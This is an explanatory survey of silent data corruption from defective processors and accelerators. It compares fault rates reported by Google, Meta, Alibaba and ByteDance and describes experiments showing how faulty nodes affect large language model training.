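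Suppose a fleet has 100,000 cores, of which one in 1,000 is defective, and every core runs the same 10-second program all day. Each core completes 8,640 runs. If the fault is in the multiplier 40 percent of the time, and such a fault corrupts the output 5 percent of the time, the average defective core produces about 173 corrupted runs a day from multiplier faults. The 100 defective cores together produce 17,280, out of 864 million runs in the whole fleet. One core in 1,000 is bad, but only one run in 50,000 is wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

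To estimate P_SDC, Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated five CPU designs in software. They modelled the adders and multipliers gate by gate, fixed one gate at 0 or 1, ran 30 programs and compared the outputs with those of a fault-free run. They repeated this for about 225,000 simulated faulty chips. For P_faulty, they assumed that every gate is equally likely to be defective. Under this assumption, a multiplier is about 30 times as likely to have a fault as an adder because it has about 30 times as many gates.

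The defect rates for the real chips came from six years of records at Meta. Meta keeps these rates confidential, and chip makers do not reveal which units tend to fail, so the published results only compare designs with each other. CPU B had 22 percent fewer defective chips than CPU E, but its estimated rate of corrupted runs was 19 percent higher. CPU B has more of the units whose errors tend to reach a program's output.

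Silent errors come mainly from the floating-point and vector units. Programs use ordinary integer adders to calculate memory addresses and decide which instruction comes next, so a fault there tends to cause a crash. A wrong result from a vector unit usually passes into the output. In Meta's heavy stress tests of each type of unit, vector units produced hundreds to thousands of times as many silent errors as integer adders.

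The simulation probably overstates how often real chips corrupt a run, because its faulty gates are always stuck, while many real faults are intermittent. Chatzopoulos and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound.

Mitra and colleagues tested CPUs already known to cause SDC and found that the median chip gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of a million had this error rate, they would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day under continuous testing. The true total is probably higher, because the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst chips are. At Alibaba, some processors made hundreds of errors a minute in tests they were known to fail.

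### Why the rates differ

| Source | What it counts | Rate per million | Range between designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Faulty cores | A few per several thousand machines | No figures |
| Meta | Devices that cause SDC | About 1,000 | Relative figures only |
| Wang and colleagues (Alibaba) | Processors that cause SDC | 361 | 8 to 929 |
| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | Chips that cause SDC | About 1,000 | 318 to 1,857 |
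| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | Chips replaced for any manufacturing defect | About 5,000 | No figures |
| Chatzopoulos and colleagues (Athens and Meta) | Corrupted program runs | Relative figures only | CPU B 19 percent above CPU E |

Alibaba's rate is about a third of Google's and Meta's. Rates for the processor designs in Alibaba's fleet differ by a factor of more than 100, so the mix of designs in a fleet could account for the whole gap. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba bought better chips.

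The reported rate also depends on whether a survey counts machines, processors or cores. If one core is faulty among 1,000 machines, each with two 32-core processors, the rate is one in 1,000 machines, one in 2,000 processors or one in 64,000 cores. Google's 2021 figure is a ratio of faulty cores to machines, so it is hard to compare with the others. Every core was affected in about half of Alibaba's faulty processors, whereas Google had reported that this was unusual. Wang and colleagues think this difference arose because their tests were better at finding faults in the way cores share data.

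The number of chips known to be faulty can only grow, so it depends partly on a platform's age. A platform in service for six years has had more time to wear and has been through more tests than one installed last year. Google counts faults over a chip's lifetime, while Alibaba's survey covers 32 months of testing.

The choice of tests may have the largest effect on how many faulty chips a survey finds. Alibaba mainly used programs from the chip manufacturer. Mitra and colleagues warn that manufacturers and data centres sometimes use very similar tests, and a faulty chip that passed a test in the factory may well pass it again. Google also investigates crashes, as well as errors that its users notice, and so finds faulty chips that a fixed set of tests would miss.

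The companies also spend very different amounts of time on testing. Alibaba ran regular tests every three months, and each round took over ten hours per processor. Fleetscanner's 4 billion seconds of testing over three years would give each machine little more than an hour if Meta had a million machines, and less if it had the millions that Dixit and colleagues mention. Yet Meta reports the higher rate, so testing time alone doesn't explain the difference in rates.

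### Faults that the tests cannot trigger

A survey can count only the faults that its tests trigger. At Google, further tests found many more faulty chips after periods when the number of new ones had fallen and the existing tests had seemed complete. According to *Silent Data Corruption*, a Google support page for cloud customers, the company now rechecks its fleet whenever a substantially better test becomes available. The page describes the company's methods as finding most, but not all, defective CPUs.

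In Alibaba's logs for one group of tens of thousands of CPUs, only 73 of the 633 test programs found any faults. Some of the other 560 may test for faults that those CPUs did not have, and others may have failed to trigger faults that were present, but it is impossible to tell from the logs which explanation applies to which program. Wang and colleagues know of faulty processors that all 633 programs missed because the errors appeared only when several threads competed for the same data in complicated ways.

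Vavelidou and colleagues inserted extra checks into test programs and ran them on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or already confirmed as defective. The extra checks repeated individual instructions and compared the results, instead of checking only the program's final output. They detected 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' original checks.

Of the 100 defective servers analysed, only one produced errors when a test repeated a single instruction. The others produced errors only on longer sequences of instructions, in some cases whole programs, so a survey that relies on short tests would miss most of these faults. The new checks, like replay on a single chip, miss an instruction that gives the same wrong answer every time.

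The median chip in Google's measurements produced one wrong output every 51 days, so it would usually pass a ten-hour test. Accelerators are similarly hard to test. Zheng and colleagues report that standard small test programs miss over 60 percent of defective GPUs.

Operators partly avoid these problems by looking for suspicious crashes. Google flags a core if it accounts for at least 80 percent of a machine's operating-system crashes in a month, with at least five crashes in at least three different parts of the code. A software bug would normally crash the same part of the code repeatedly, on any core. More than 70 percent of the cores flagged this way turned out to cause SDC. Meta's similar system, Hardware Sentinel, analyses program errors recorded by the operating system and, by Meta's account, outperforms the company's test-based methods by 41 percent.

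These systems depend on faulty chips also causing visible failures, which they often do. Chatzopoulos and colleagues report that crashes in Meta's fleet are at least two to three times as frequent as silent corruptions.

### How long faults go unnoticed

The surveys rarely show when a chip gave its first wrong result, but they do record how often each machine is tested. This puts a rough limit on how long a fault that the test can catch goes undetected. In 2022, Meta reported that Fleetscanner tested the average machine once every 180 days. If a fault began at a random time and the next test was certain to find it, the average wait would be 90 days. Meta has since shortened the interval to between 45 and 60 days, which cuts the average wait to 30 days or less. Ripple covers the fleet in about a week.

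The delay can be much longer for faults that a test catches only sometimes. Some of Alibaba's faulty processors passed every test before production and then several rounds of regular tests. A pass does not prove that the chip was healthy at the time, as with the ByteDance GPU that passed its tests after a reboot.

Dixit and colleagues describe a device on which Meta ran the same sequence of calculations every day. It gave correct answers for six months and then began to fail. The most likely explanation is that the chip had deteriorated, although a change in temperature or voltage could have exposed an older weakness. In those calculations, the fault went unnoticed for no more than a day. A chip's age when its fault is found therefore does not show how long the fault went undetected. Wang and colleagues list the ages of ten faulty processors, which ranged from six months to just over three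 years, but they do not establish how much of that time the processors spent giving wrong answers.

On one widely used Google platform, most defective machines got as far as live service. The figures include every kind of manufacturing defect, not only those that cause SDC:

| How Google found the defective machine | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests before it took on any work | 12 percent |
| Tests during its service life | 29 percent |
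| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49 percent |
| Checks built into important software services | 10 percent |

88 percent of these machines went into service before anyone identified them as faulty, compared with about 10 percent of the faulty processors in Alibaba's survey. Part of the gap comes from how the surveys were done. Alibaba's survey counts chips that failed its tests, so it leaves out those that only an investigation of crashes or user complaints would have exposed. Google's first row covers only a few days of testing after installation, while Alibaba's figure combines three stages.

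Once a faulty chip is in service, errors can build up quickly. A single processor caused one Alibaba service to falsely report invalid data 26 times in about four and a half hours. In another case, a processor intermittently miscalculated checksums, the short codes that software uses to verify stored data. A storage application kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksums, and engineers spent weeks debugging before they found the processor. Because the application was already checking its data, the errors were visible almost from the start, and nearly all of the known delay came from finding their cause. Mitra and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Google, where experts can take several months to prove that a suspect chip is defective.

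## Records from accelerators in large training runs

A large training run keeps thousands of accelerators working on one calculation for weeks or months, so rare faults have far more chances to appear than in a test lasting minutes. Since 2023, several AI developers have published figures on how often SDC disrupted such runs, though they did not all count the same thing. Google and Meta mostly recorded errors that disrupted training enough to prompt an investigation. ByteDance also ran a detector that looked for wrong results even when training appeared normal.

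### The first Gemini models and Llama 3

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, says the company expected SDC to affect training every week or two. Google trained the largest model on TPUs, its own AI chips, in several data centres. It did not publish the number of chips, so the expected frequency can't be converted into a rate per chip.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or one every nine days, but classed these six as suspected hardware problems, not confirmed ones. It listed another 148 interruptions under "faulty GPU", which could easily include some arithmetic errors as well.

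Automated tools handled almost all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. This automation kept the job running but gave engineers less reason to find the cause of each interruption.

### Replayed steps in Gemini 2.5

On earlier large runs, Google's engineers could spend many hours finding a machine with silent data corruption, and then had to redo many training steps that it might have corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. It also compared checksums from each chip to find the source of any corruption.

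According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the software replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays turned out to involve genuine hardware corruption:

0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015

That is about one step in 6,700. The other 94 percent of replays found no corruption, presumably because training metrics also jump for harmless reasons.

Converting this into a rate per chip requires the length of a step and the number of chips. Google gave neither, saying only that the run used multiple pods of 8,960 TPUs each. If a step took 10 seconds and the run used two pods, corruption would turn up about every 18.5 hours, or once per 330,000 chip-hours, several times as often as in the GPU records below. Both inputs are guesses, though, and one bad chip may have spoiled several steps before the software removed it.

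Whatever the true rate, it leaves out errors too small to disturb the metrics, because the software had no reason to replay those steps.

Google's engineers write that they now identify a faulty chip within a few minutes of its first intermittent errors. They can know this only for chips whose errors made the metrics look suspicious. If a chip produced slightly wrong numbers for a month before its first large error, the engineers would still count it as a quick detection.

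### Seven servers behind 37 interruptions

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Of these, 37 (5.5 percent) fall under a heading that combines SDC with numerical errors such as NaNs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, an average of about five interruptions per server.

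Finding the cause of these interruptions took from several hours to several days. Meta's engineers discovered some corruption only when they evaluated the model, so it had passed every check during training. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and used diagnostic tools to identify it as faulty. A jump that large is obvious to anyone who looks at the affected weights, but a change of a few percent would probably have gone unnoticed.

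In the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs were the most common cause of interruptions. In the later job, faulty GPU computation accounted for only 50 of the 678 interruptions, a low share that Salpekar and colleagues attribute partly to aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. The share due to SDC rose from 1.4 percent in the Llama 3 run to 5.5 percent in the later job, but the later job used a broader category, which may explain much of the increase.

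Poolside, a smaller developer that makes coding models, has also run into SDC. It trained its two Laguna models on 6,144 and 2,048 GPUs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside's engineers compare hashes (short codes computed from the data) during training to catch SDC from defective GPUs. They found one bad machine because the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, had reached about a million.

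### ByteDance's detector

The best evidence on silent errors comes from Lei and colleagues, who built a detector into ByteDance's training software. The detector runs checksum tests on a sample of the large multiplications and compares intermediate results with the values the software recalculates later.

The detector ran for 35 million GPU-hours and caught 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of these incidents caused a visible training failure, such as an unexpected NaN, while the other 15 (83 percent of the total) were silent.

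With only 18 incidents, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the silent share runs from about 59 to 96 percent. The estimate could be too high because ByteDance removed faulty GPUs after the detector caught them, and some of those GPUs might have caused visible failures if they had stayed in the job. It could also be too low because the detector checked only part of the arithmetic, to keep the slowdown to 0.86 percent, and most of the errors it missed were probably silent.

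Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults in two other ways. They reviewed unexplained training failures and found only the GPU whose errors fell outside the detector's coverage. They also periodically reran whole training tasks, and the losses matched. These results make it less likely that the detector missed many faults, although a rerun can miss a rare error.

Permanent faults caused all 18 incidents, but the incidents were spread across 13 GPUs, so at least eight of those GPUs had only one each.

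ByteDance had also stress-tested its GPUs before using them in production training. The 13 faulty ones had either passed those tests or developed their faults afterwards, so the incident rate includes only incidents that occurred despite screening. A cluster without screening would presumably have more incidents.

#### Fewer incidents in the second half

Thirteen of the 18 incidents happened in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to removing faulty GPUs. This is plausible because a permanent fault keeps producing errors until someone removes the chip.

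There were too few incidents to be sure that the rate changed. If it had stayed constant, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time, and more often if several incidents came from the same GPU within a short period.

### The records in one unit

Dividing GPU-hours by incidents makes runs of different sizes comparable:

GPU-hours per incident = (number of GPUs × hours) / incidents

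Llama 3 training had one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, approximately (16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours / 6 incidents). ByteDance had one per 1.9 million, approximately (35 million GPU-hours / 18 incidents). A job on 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so at ByteDance's rate it would have an incident about every eight days.

Salpekar and colleagues report an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, but do not say how long their job ran. If each server holds eight GPUs, a common arrangement, then 1,000 servers use 192,000 GPU-hours a day, and there was one interruption of any kind per 83,000 GPU-hours. Since 5.5 percent of the interruptions involved numerical errors or SDC, there was one such interruption per 1.5 million GPU-hours.

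| Record | What counts as an incident | GPU-hours per incident | Days between incidents on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Interruption put down to SDC | 3.5 million | 15 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruption from numerical errors or SDC | 1.5 million | 6 |
| ByteDance, all incidents | SDC that the detector caught | 1.9 million | 8 |
| ByteDance, visible incidents | SDC that also caused a training failure | 11.7 million | 49 |

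The first three rates are fairly close, given how different the methods were. The gap between Llama 3 and ByteDance could be due to chance, because Llama 3 recorded only six incidents. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one incident per 1.6 million GPU-hours to one per 9.6 million, approximately.

The last row is more surprising because, counting only visible failures, ByteDance had far fewer than Meta. One likely reason is that the detector led engineers to remove bad GPUs early. Meta's seven bad servers interrupted the job 37 times, and removing each server after its first error would have prevented most of those interruptions. ByteDance's screening may also have helped, and the two companies may have used different GPUs.

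Counting faulty devices instead of incidents reverses the comparison. Meta's later job ran for roughly 57 million GPU-hours (by the same calculation) and exposed seven bad servers, or one per 8 million GPU-hours. ByteDance found one bad GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours. A detector that looks for silent errors should find more bad devices than waiting for interruptions does. These figures are consistent with that, although other differences between the fleets could also contribute.

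These records are harder to compare with the rate of about one faulty chip in a thousand from Google's and Meta's fleets. If ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours all came from the same 10,000 GPUs, the deployment lasted about five months and 1.3 GPUs per thousand were faulty. But the jobs may have run on more GPUs, which would make the rate lower.

### Why visible incidents understate the total

An error stops a training job only if it is large or occurs in a sensitive part of the computation. If only one incident in six was visible during Llama 3's training, as at ByteDance, the six known incidents would imply about 36 in total, or one every day and a half. That ratio may not apply to Meta's hardware, but it suggests how many incidents a count of interruptions could miss.

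Some visible failures are also misclassified. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that tries simple remedies first. In 19 large training jobs, restarting the job with no other change resolved 22.7 percent of failures. The system's design assumes that these failures have temporary causes, such as a network link that briefly drops out.

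A GPU that malfunctions once every few days would look much the same, since it would probably work correctly after the restart. The system replays the job on smaller groups of machines to look for SDC only when everything else has failed, and 1.23 percent of failures reached that step.

Faulty arithmetic can also cause a job to hang, or stop making progress without an error message. At ByteDance, one job hung during a model evaluation. The system removed six suspect machines, and after several days of stress tests, engineers found defective computing cores in two of them. A count of only NaNs and strange loss values would have missed this case.

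Error counts can also overstate silent data corruption. To show how common the problem is, Zheng and colleagues mention 6,096 "implicit errors" that ByteDance recorded in three months. Wan and colleagues break these down into 5,506 hangs, 442 slowdowns and 148 NaNs, across 778,135 training jobs. Most of the hangs and slowdowns probably had nothing to do with wrong arithmetic.

Bad data and software bugs can produce NaNs, as can faulty chips. Wan and colleagues give causes for four NaN incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Three came from the infrastructure, which includes hardware and shared systems such as storage, and one came from the user's code.

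### How long the searches took

Most of the published times measure how long engineers searched after they knew something was wrong. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's automated system took 71 minutes on average, and up to two hours, to resolve a NaN, compared with 10 seconds for a GPU memory error. In another case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that miscalculated only with certain types of number.

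The detection delay may be far longer, and if a fault disrupts nothing, nobody starts looking for it. ByteDance's detector shortens the delay for the calculations it covers, but Lei and colleagues don't say how long the 13 GPUs had been producing errors before the detector first caught one.

### How 23 faulty GPUs came to light

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that they had confirmed as sources of silent data corruption. Ten of them failed offline stress tests in which engineers ran real training workloads and checked the numbers. The other 13 first showed their faults in live training jobs.

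The first signs in those jobs included NaNs, crashes, data of the wrong shape, unexpected errors from the GPU's software, and models that learned less well than they should have. All 13 faults interrupted a job, either by crashing it or by producing results so odd that engineers stopped it.

This seems to contradict Lei and colleagues' finding that most incidents are silent, since both studies come from ByteDance. The difference probably comes from how each study found its GPUs. Engineers looked for a faulty GPU in a live job only after something had visibly gone wrong, so a GPU that did no visible damage was unlikely to be among the 13. The 23 GPUs are therefore evidence of the kinds of trouble faulty chips cause, but not of what share of their errors stay silent.

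The same applies to the 40 faulty GPUs that ByteDance had identified with its newer diagnosis system by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. That system also starts searching only after a suspicious event, such as a loss spike.

### When the faults appeared

Zheng and colleagues also recorded how long each GPU had been in service when engineers first detected SDC. Burn-in is a period of heavy testing before a chip goes into service.

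| Time of first detected SDC | Share of faulty GPUs |
|---|---|
| During burn-in | 25 percent |
| Within the first two months of service | 25 percent |
| Between two and six months | 10 percent |
| Around one year | 40 percent |

If these shares describe the 23 GPUs, they correspond to about six, six, two and nine devices. Three quarters of the faults were found only after the GPUs entered service. At Alibaba, by contrast, tests before production caught about 90 percent of the faulty processors in its survey, but the survey counted only chips that failed its tests.

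The pattern resembles what reliability engineers call a bathtub curve, in which failures are common early in life, become less common, and then rise again as parts wear out. ByteDance's GPUs developed new faults at about 12.5 percent of the total per month in the first two months, and about 2.5 percent per month in the next four. On this reading, the large group around one year would be the start of wear-out.

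But the table gives the time when someone noticed each fault, which may have begun earlier. Some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs produced errors every time engineers replayed the workload that had exposed them, while the least error-prone did so about once in 100 million replays. A GPU that produces errors so rarely could have been faulty from the first day and gone unnoticed for a year.

The cluster around one year could also have appeared because ByteDance introduced a new model or a better diagnosis system when many of its GPUs were about a year old, and so found many old faults at once. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many healthy GPUs reached each age, a number needed to work out how the risk to a single GPU changes over time.

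### Ageing or manufacturing defects

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the faults come from gradual wear, not manufacturing defects. They cite the GPU vendor's analysis, which suggests that months of intensive computation electrically stress the circuits and slowly change their resistance, which could make signals arrive too late for the clock.

Google's engineers attribute more of the problem to the factory. Mitra and colleagues trace it mainly to defective chips that passed factory tests.

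The best evidence for ageing is that ByteDance's faulty GPUs typically made errors increasingly often once they had started. An unchanging flaw would not cause that increase by itself, although a heavier workload might. Meta's processor that began to fail after six months of correct answers also suggests ageing. The spread of detection dates, which Zheng and colleagues emphasise, is weaker evidence, because rare errors from defects present from the start would also appear at scattered times.

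Ageing alone does not easily explain why so few GPUs fail. Thousands of them do the same work in the same cluster for months, and nearly all keep giving correct results. Those that fail probably differed from the rest to begin with, perhaps because one connection was too thin. If so, these chips are weak from manufacture and start to fail after enough use.

Ma and colleagues attribute silent data corruption in training mainly to hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long stress. Meta says that silent errors are often due to defects in the silicon, but it also describes wear-out, in which devices begin to fail only after months of use. Google's own figures are also consistent with wear-out, since some of the defective chips it sent back to vendors failed tests that they had once passed. Part of the disagreement about causes may therefore be about what to call a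 chip that leaves the factory with a weak spot and breaks a year later.

The decline in incidents that Lei and colleagues observed is consistent with the cluster having a limited number of bad GPUs, which fell as engineers removed them. If ageing were producing new faults quickly, the decline should level off or reverse as the cluster got older. A deployment equivalent to about five months on 10,000 GPUs is too short to show whether this happens, especially if wear-out begins at around a year.

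An operator could distinguish between the two explanations by running the same recorded training workload on every GPU when it arrives and again every few months. A GPU that passed many long runs and later failed repeatedly would almost certainly have changed. The runs would have to be very long to provide evidence about the rarest errors.

The detection delay depends heavily on when the fault began. A GPU that engineers caught at one year old may have given wrong results for only a few days if it had just worn out, but it could have been corrupting training runs for the whole year if it left the factory with an active fault.

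## Experiments on chips known to be faulty

Production records rarely show what healthy hardware would have computed, so researchers have to run the same training job on a faulty machine and a healthy one to measure how much difference the errors made. Ma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon Web Services, did this with 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. ByteDance's engineers have run smaller tests on individual GPUs.

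### Fifteen pairs of servers

Each of the 15 servers, or nodes, contains several accelerators. The provider tests a node when it arrives in the data centre and again when a customer returns it. One test is a short language-model training run whose results must match stored values exactly.

Ma and colleagues paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at the same time. Their compiler fixed the order of every calculation, which removed the rounding differences that had made Adept's early runs hard to compare. All the healthy nodes produced identical results down to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

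But one wrong value changes everything computed from it, which makes new errors hard to tell from the effects of old ones. The researchers therefore copied correct values from the healthy node to the faulty one at different points:

| What they copied | How often | What the remaining difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Results of each block in the model | After every block | Errors that arise within one block |
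| The model's weights | After every training step | Error in one step's gradient |
| Nothing | Never | The combined effect of all errors so far |

A block here is one of the two main parts of a transformer layer. The attention block combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately. All comparisons ran on the healthy node, so no faulty chip was used to check its own output.

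The model had the same design as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but the block-level experiment used only half the layers. That experiment ran for 4,500 steps and the other two for 2,500.

### Wrong values inside the model

On node 11, the worst, about 2.9 percent of the values from the attention blocks were wrong in the forward pass. Node 10 had about 0.5 percent. On every other node, the corresponding rate was below one in 60,000, and nodes 2, 3 and 12 had no errors in any block.

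The errors came in bursts. Nodes 7 and 14 gave correct results most of the time, with occasional spikes of errors. Nodes 10 and 11 made the most errors in the first few steps, probably because starting a training run puts a heavier load on the whole system.

To measure the size of the errors, Ma and colleagues used the relative error:

relative error = |wrong value − correct value| / |correct value|

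They averaged this over the wrong values in each block and recorded the highest average for each node, which was 0.018 on node 15 and 9.6 trillion on node 9.

The second figure may be misleading, because relative error can be very large when the correct value is close to zero. If a chip returns 1 instead of a billionth, the relative error is about a billion, even though the result is off by less than 1. The published figures do not show how many of the largest errors were of this kind.

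### Small errors in the gradient

For the second experiment, Ma and colleagues treated the gradient as an arrow with one coordinate for each weight. If *g* is the correct gradient and *g′* is the one from the faulty node, the error in a step is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where the double bars mean the length of the arrow. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so an error of 5.1 percent moves the arrow's tip by 0.255.

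Node 11 produced that 5.1 percent error, the worst in any step on any node. Six other nodes had worst errors between 1 and 4 percent, and the remaining eight stayed below 1 percent.

These errors seem surprisingly small compared with some of the wrong values inside the blocks. One likely reason is that each step summed contributions from about a million tokens (256 sequences of 4,096 tokens each), and only a few of those contributions were badly wrong. Many of the largest relative errors may also have been small in absolute terms. The two experiments were also separate runs, so the most extreme errors in the first may not have recurred in the second.

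Training can usually cope with errors of a few percent because each batch of examples already gives only a rough estimate of the ideal gradient. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many steps. An error that always pushed the weights in the same direction would not cancel, but we can't tell from an error's length whether its direction stays the same from step to step.

### The same loss with different weights

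In the third experiment, the researchers let the errors accumulate. The model's weights on each of the 15 faulty nodes drifted steadily away from those on its healthy partner, but the losses stayed nearly identical. This was true even of Node 10, which had made errors throughout the earlier experiments. An engineer could not have identified the faulty nodes by watching only the loss.

Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly for about 450 steps and then began to drift quickly, so a comparison of fewer steps would not have revealed the fault.

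Most of the nodes' weights drifted at similar rates, even though Node 11 made far more errors than most of the others.

This makes sense if training itself magnifies small differences. Suppose that one error makes two models differ by a small amount *d*₀, and that each later step multiplies the difference by *r*:

d_t = d₀ × r^t

If the difference between the two models doubled every 10 steps (an invented figure), it would grow about a thousandfold in 100 steps, so a node whose first error was a thousand times smaller would be only about 100 steps behind. Once the models are well apart, how fast they separate depends mostly on how training moves the weights, and further hardware errors add little.

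Ma and colleagues explain the drift in a similar way. They picture a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. Where the landscape is steep and uneven, a small change to the weights can send the model down a different valley, and the shape of the landscape then determines how far the model moves from the path it would otherwise have taken.

Research on healthy hardware supports this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect weakened rapidly as training went on. Ma and colleagues' runs covered only the first 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step schedule, so the same faults might cause slower drift later.

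A model with different weights is not necessarily worse. Shuffling the training data also leads to different weights, and nobody regards that as damage.

### Fine-tuning and the model that scored zero

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the errors made models worse at a task. On each faulty node, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model (trained it further for a narrower purpose) for six sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 90 runs.

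In 28 of the 90 runs, the model gave the same test answers as the one from the healthy node. Models from nodes 2 and 12 matched the healthy node's on all six tasks. In most of the other runs, the answers differed with little change in accuracy.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy node with the data in a different order. This changed 57 percent of the answers to a set of maths questions, while the faulty nodes that had any effect changed 32 to 42 percent. They conclude that the faults changed the answers no more than reshuffling did.

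That holds for most of their results, but not for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Reshuffling changed 14.6 percent of the answers there, and six faulty nodes changed more, up to 21.5 percent. The models from all six were still more accurate than the one from the healthy node.

Node 6 was the serious exception. Its model got every question wrong on two reading tests, CosmosQA and RACE. The healthy node's model scored 90.8 percent on CosmosQA, which tests common-sense reading. Guessing would have got some of these multiple-choice questions right, so node 6's model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

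The error measurements would not have singled out node 6:

| Node | Wrong attention values per million (forward pass) | Highest average relative error | Worst gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900 | 7,680 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 4,780 | 1,120 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 9 | 11 | 9.6 trillion | 1.7% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | None | 0.2% | 90.8% |

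The timing of loss spikes mattered more on CosmosQA. The loss spiked on nodes 4 and 7 in the middle of fine-tuning, but both models had enough training left to recover. On node 6, the loss spiked near the end, and training finished before the model could recover.

The error rates in the table come from the earlier experiments, so node 6 may have made more errors during fine-tuning. Even so, a low error rate in one workload was a poor guide to the damage in another. The ruined model would at least have been easy to notice, since any evaluation would have shown its score of zero.

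### Unstable training and NaN values

None of the 15 nodes had a loss spike during pre-training, the initial stage of training. Amazon researchers later found that the absence of spikes depended partly on the training settings. They trained a smaller model for 5,000 steps on 12 faulty nodes and varied two settings that affect how stable training is.

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. The other setting, β₂, belongs to Adam, a widely used method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps a running average *v* of each gradient entry's square and makes smaller changes where that average is high:

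v_new = β₂ × v_old + (1 − β₂) × g²

The average reflects roughly the last 20 steps when β₂ is 0.95 and about the last 1,000 when it is 0.999. At the higher value, the average responds slowly when gradients suddenly grow, so the weight changes can become too large.

| Learning rate | β₂ | Final loss on healthy node | Worst result on a faulty node | Faulty nodes at least 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
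| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | Loss 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | Loss 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | Loss 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | Loss 3.08% higher | 6 |

The faults did little harm when training was stable but much more when it was unstable. The highest learning rate gave the best result on healthy hardware but also produced the only run that diverged. A developer who tuned the learning rate on healthy machines could easily choose the value that leaves the model most vulnerable to a faulty chip.

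The researchers also trained a model with the highest learning rate on a healthy node for 2,000 steps, then continued on the faulty nodes. This time no run diverged, and the worst final loss was only 0.05 percent above the healthy result. Early training therefore seems to be the most vulnerable period, although a similar test with different settings still produced severe spikes on many faulty nodes.

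Some faulty nodes made errors only when training larger models. One gave correct results when the model represented each token with 1,024 numbers, but made errors when it used 2,048. Another made no errors on the standard model, which used 2,304 numbers per token. When the researchers raised this to 6,144, the gradients began to spike, the loss rose slowly, and eventually a NaN appeared. Larger models may put more load on the accelerator. They may also produce intermediate results so large or small that an error more easily turns them into a NaN.

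Even with every NaN-containing step skipped, the run still diverged after about 1,500 steps. The NaNs were only the most visible errors, and the other steps still used gradients that were far too large.

The researchers also tried limiting the size of each gradient entry. A strict fixed limit stopped the divergence at the highest learning rate, but it raised the loss on healthy hardware from 2.613 to 2.671. Limits that adapted to each entry's recent size worked better, though they did not remove the gap between healthy and faulty nodes. No limit prevented the NaNs in the large model.

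### Faults that depend on the numbers

ByteDance's tests give a closer view of which calculations fail. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication, using different number formats:

| Number format | GPUs with wrong results |
|---|---|
| 64-bit fractional numbers | 3 of 4 |
| 32-bit fractional numbers | 3 of 4 |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 2 of 4 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 2 of 4 |
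| bfloat16 | 0 of 4 |
| FP16, another 16-bit format | 0 of 4 |

All four GPUs would have passed a test that used only bfloat16, the usual format for training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for high-precision arithmetic fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to establish this, and ByteDance's GPU with the faulty execution unit 94 failed in bfloat16.

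In another experiment, the researchers repeated a matrix multiplication on three faulty GPUs while varying the size of the input numbers. With 32-bit inputs, two of the GPUs made errors at every size tested. The third, which they call GPU 2, made errors only when the inputs were within certain ranges. A test that used only inputs outside those ranges would have missed the fault, however many times an engineer ran the test.

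GPU 2's errors were also tiny, with average deviations below 0.001. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so rounding to that format would usually remove an error of that size, and any that remained would look like ordinary rounding errors.

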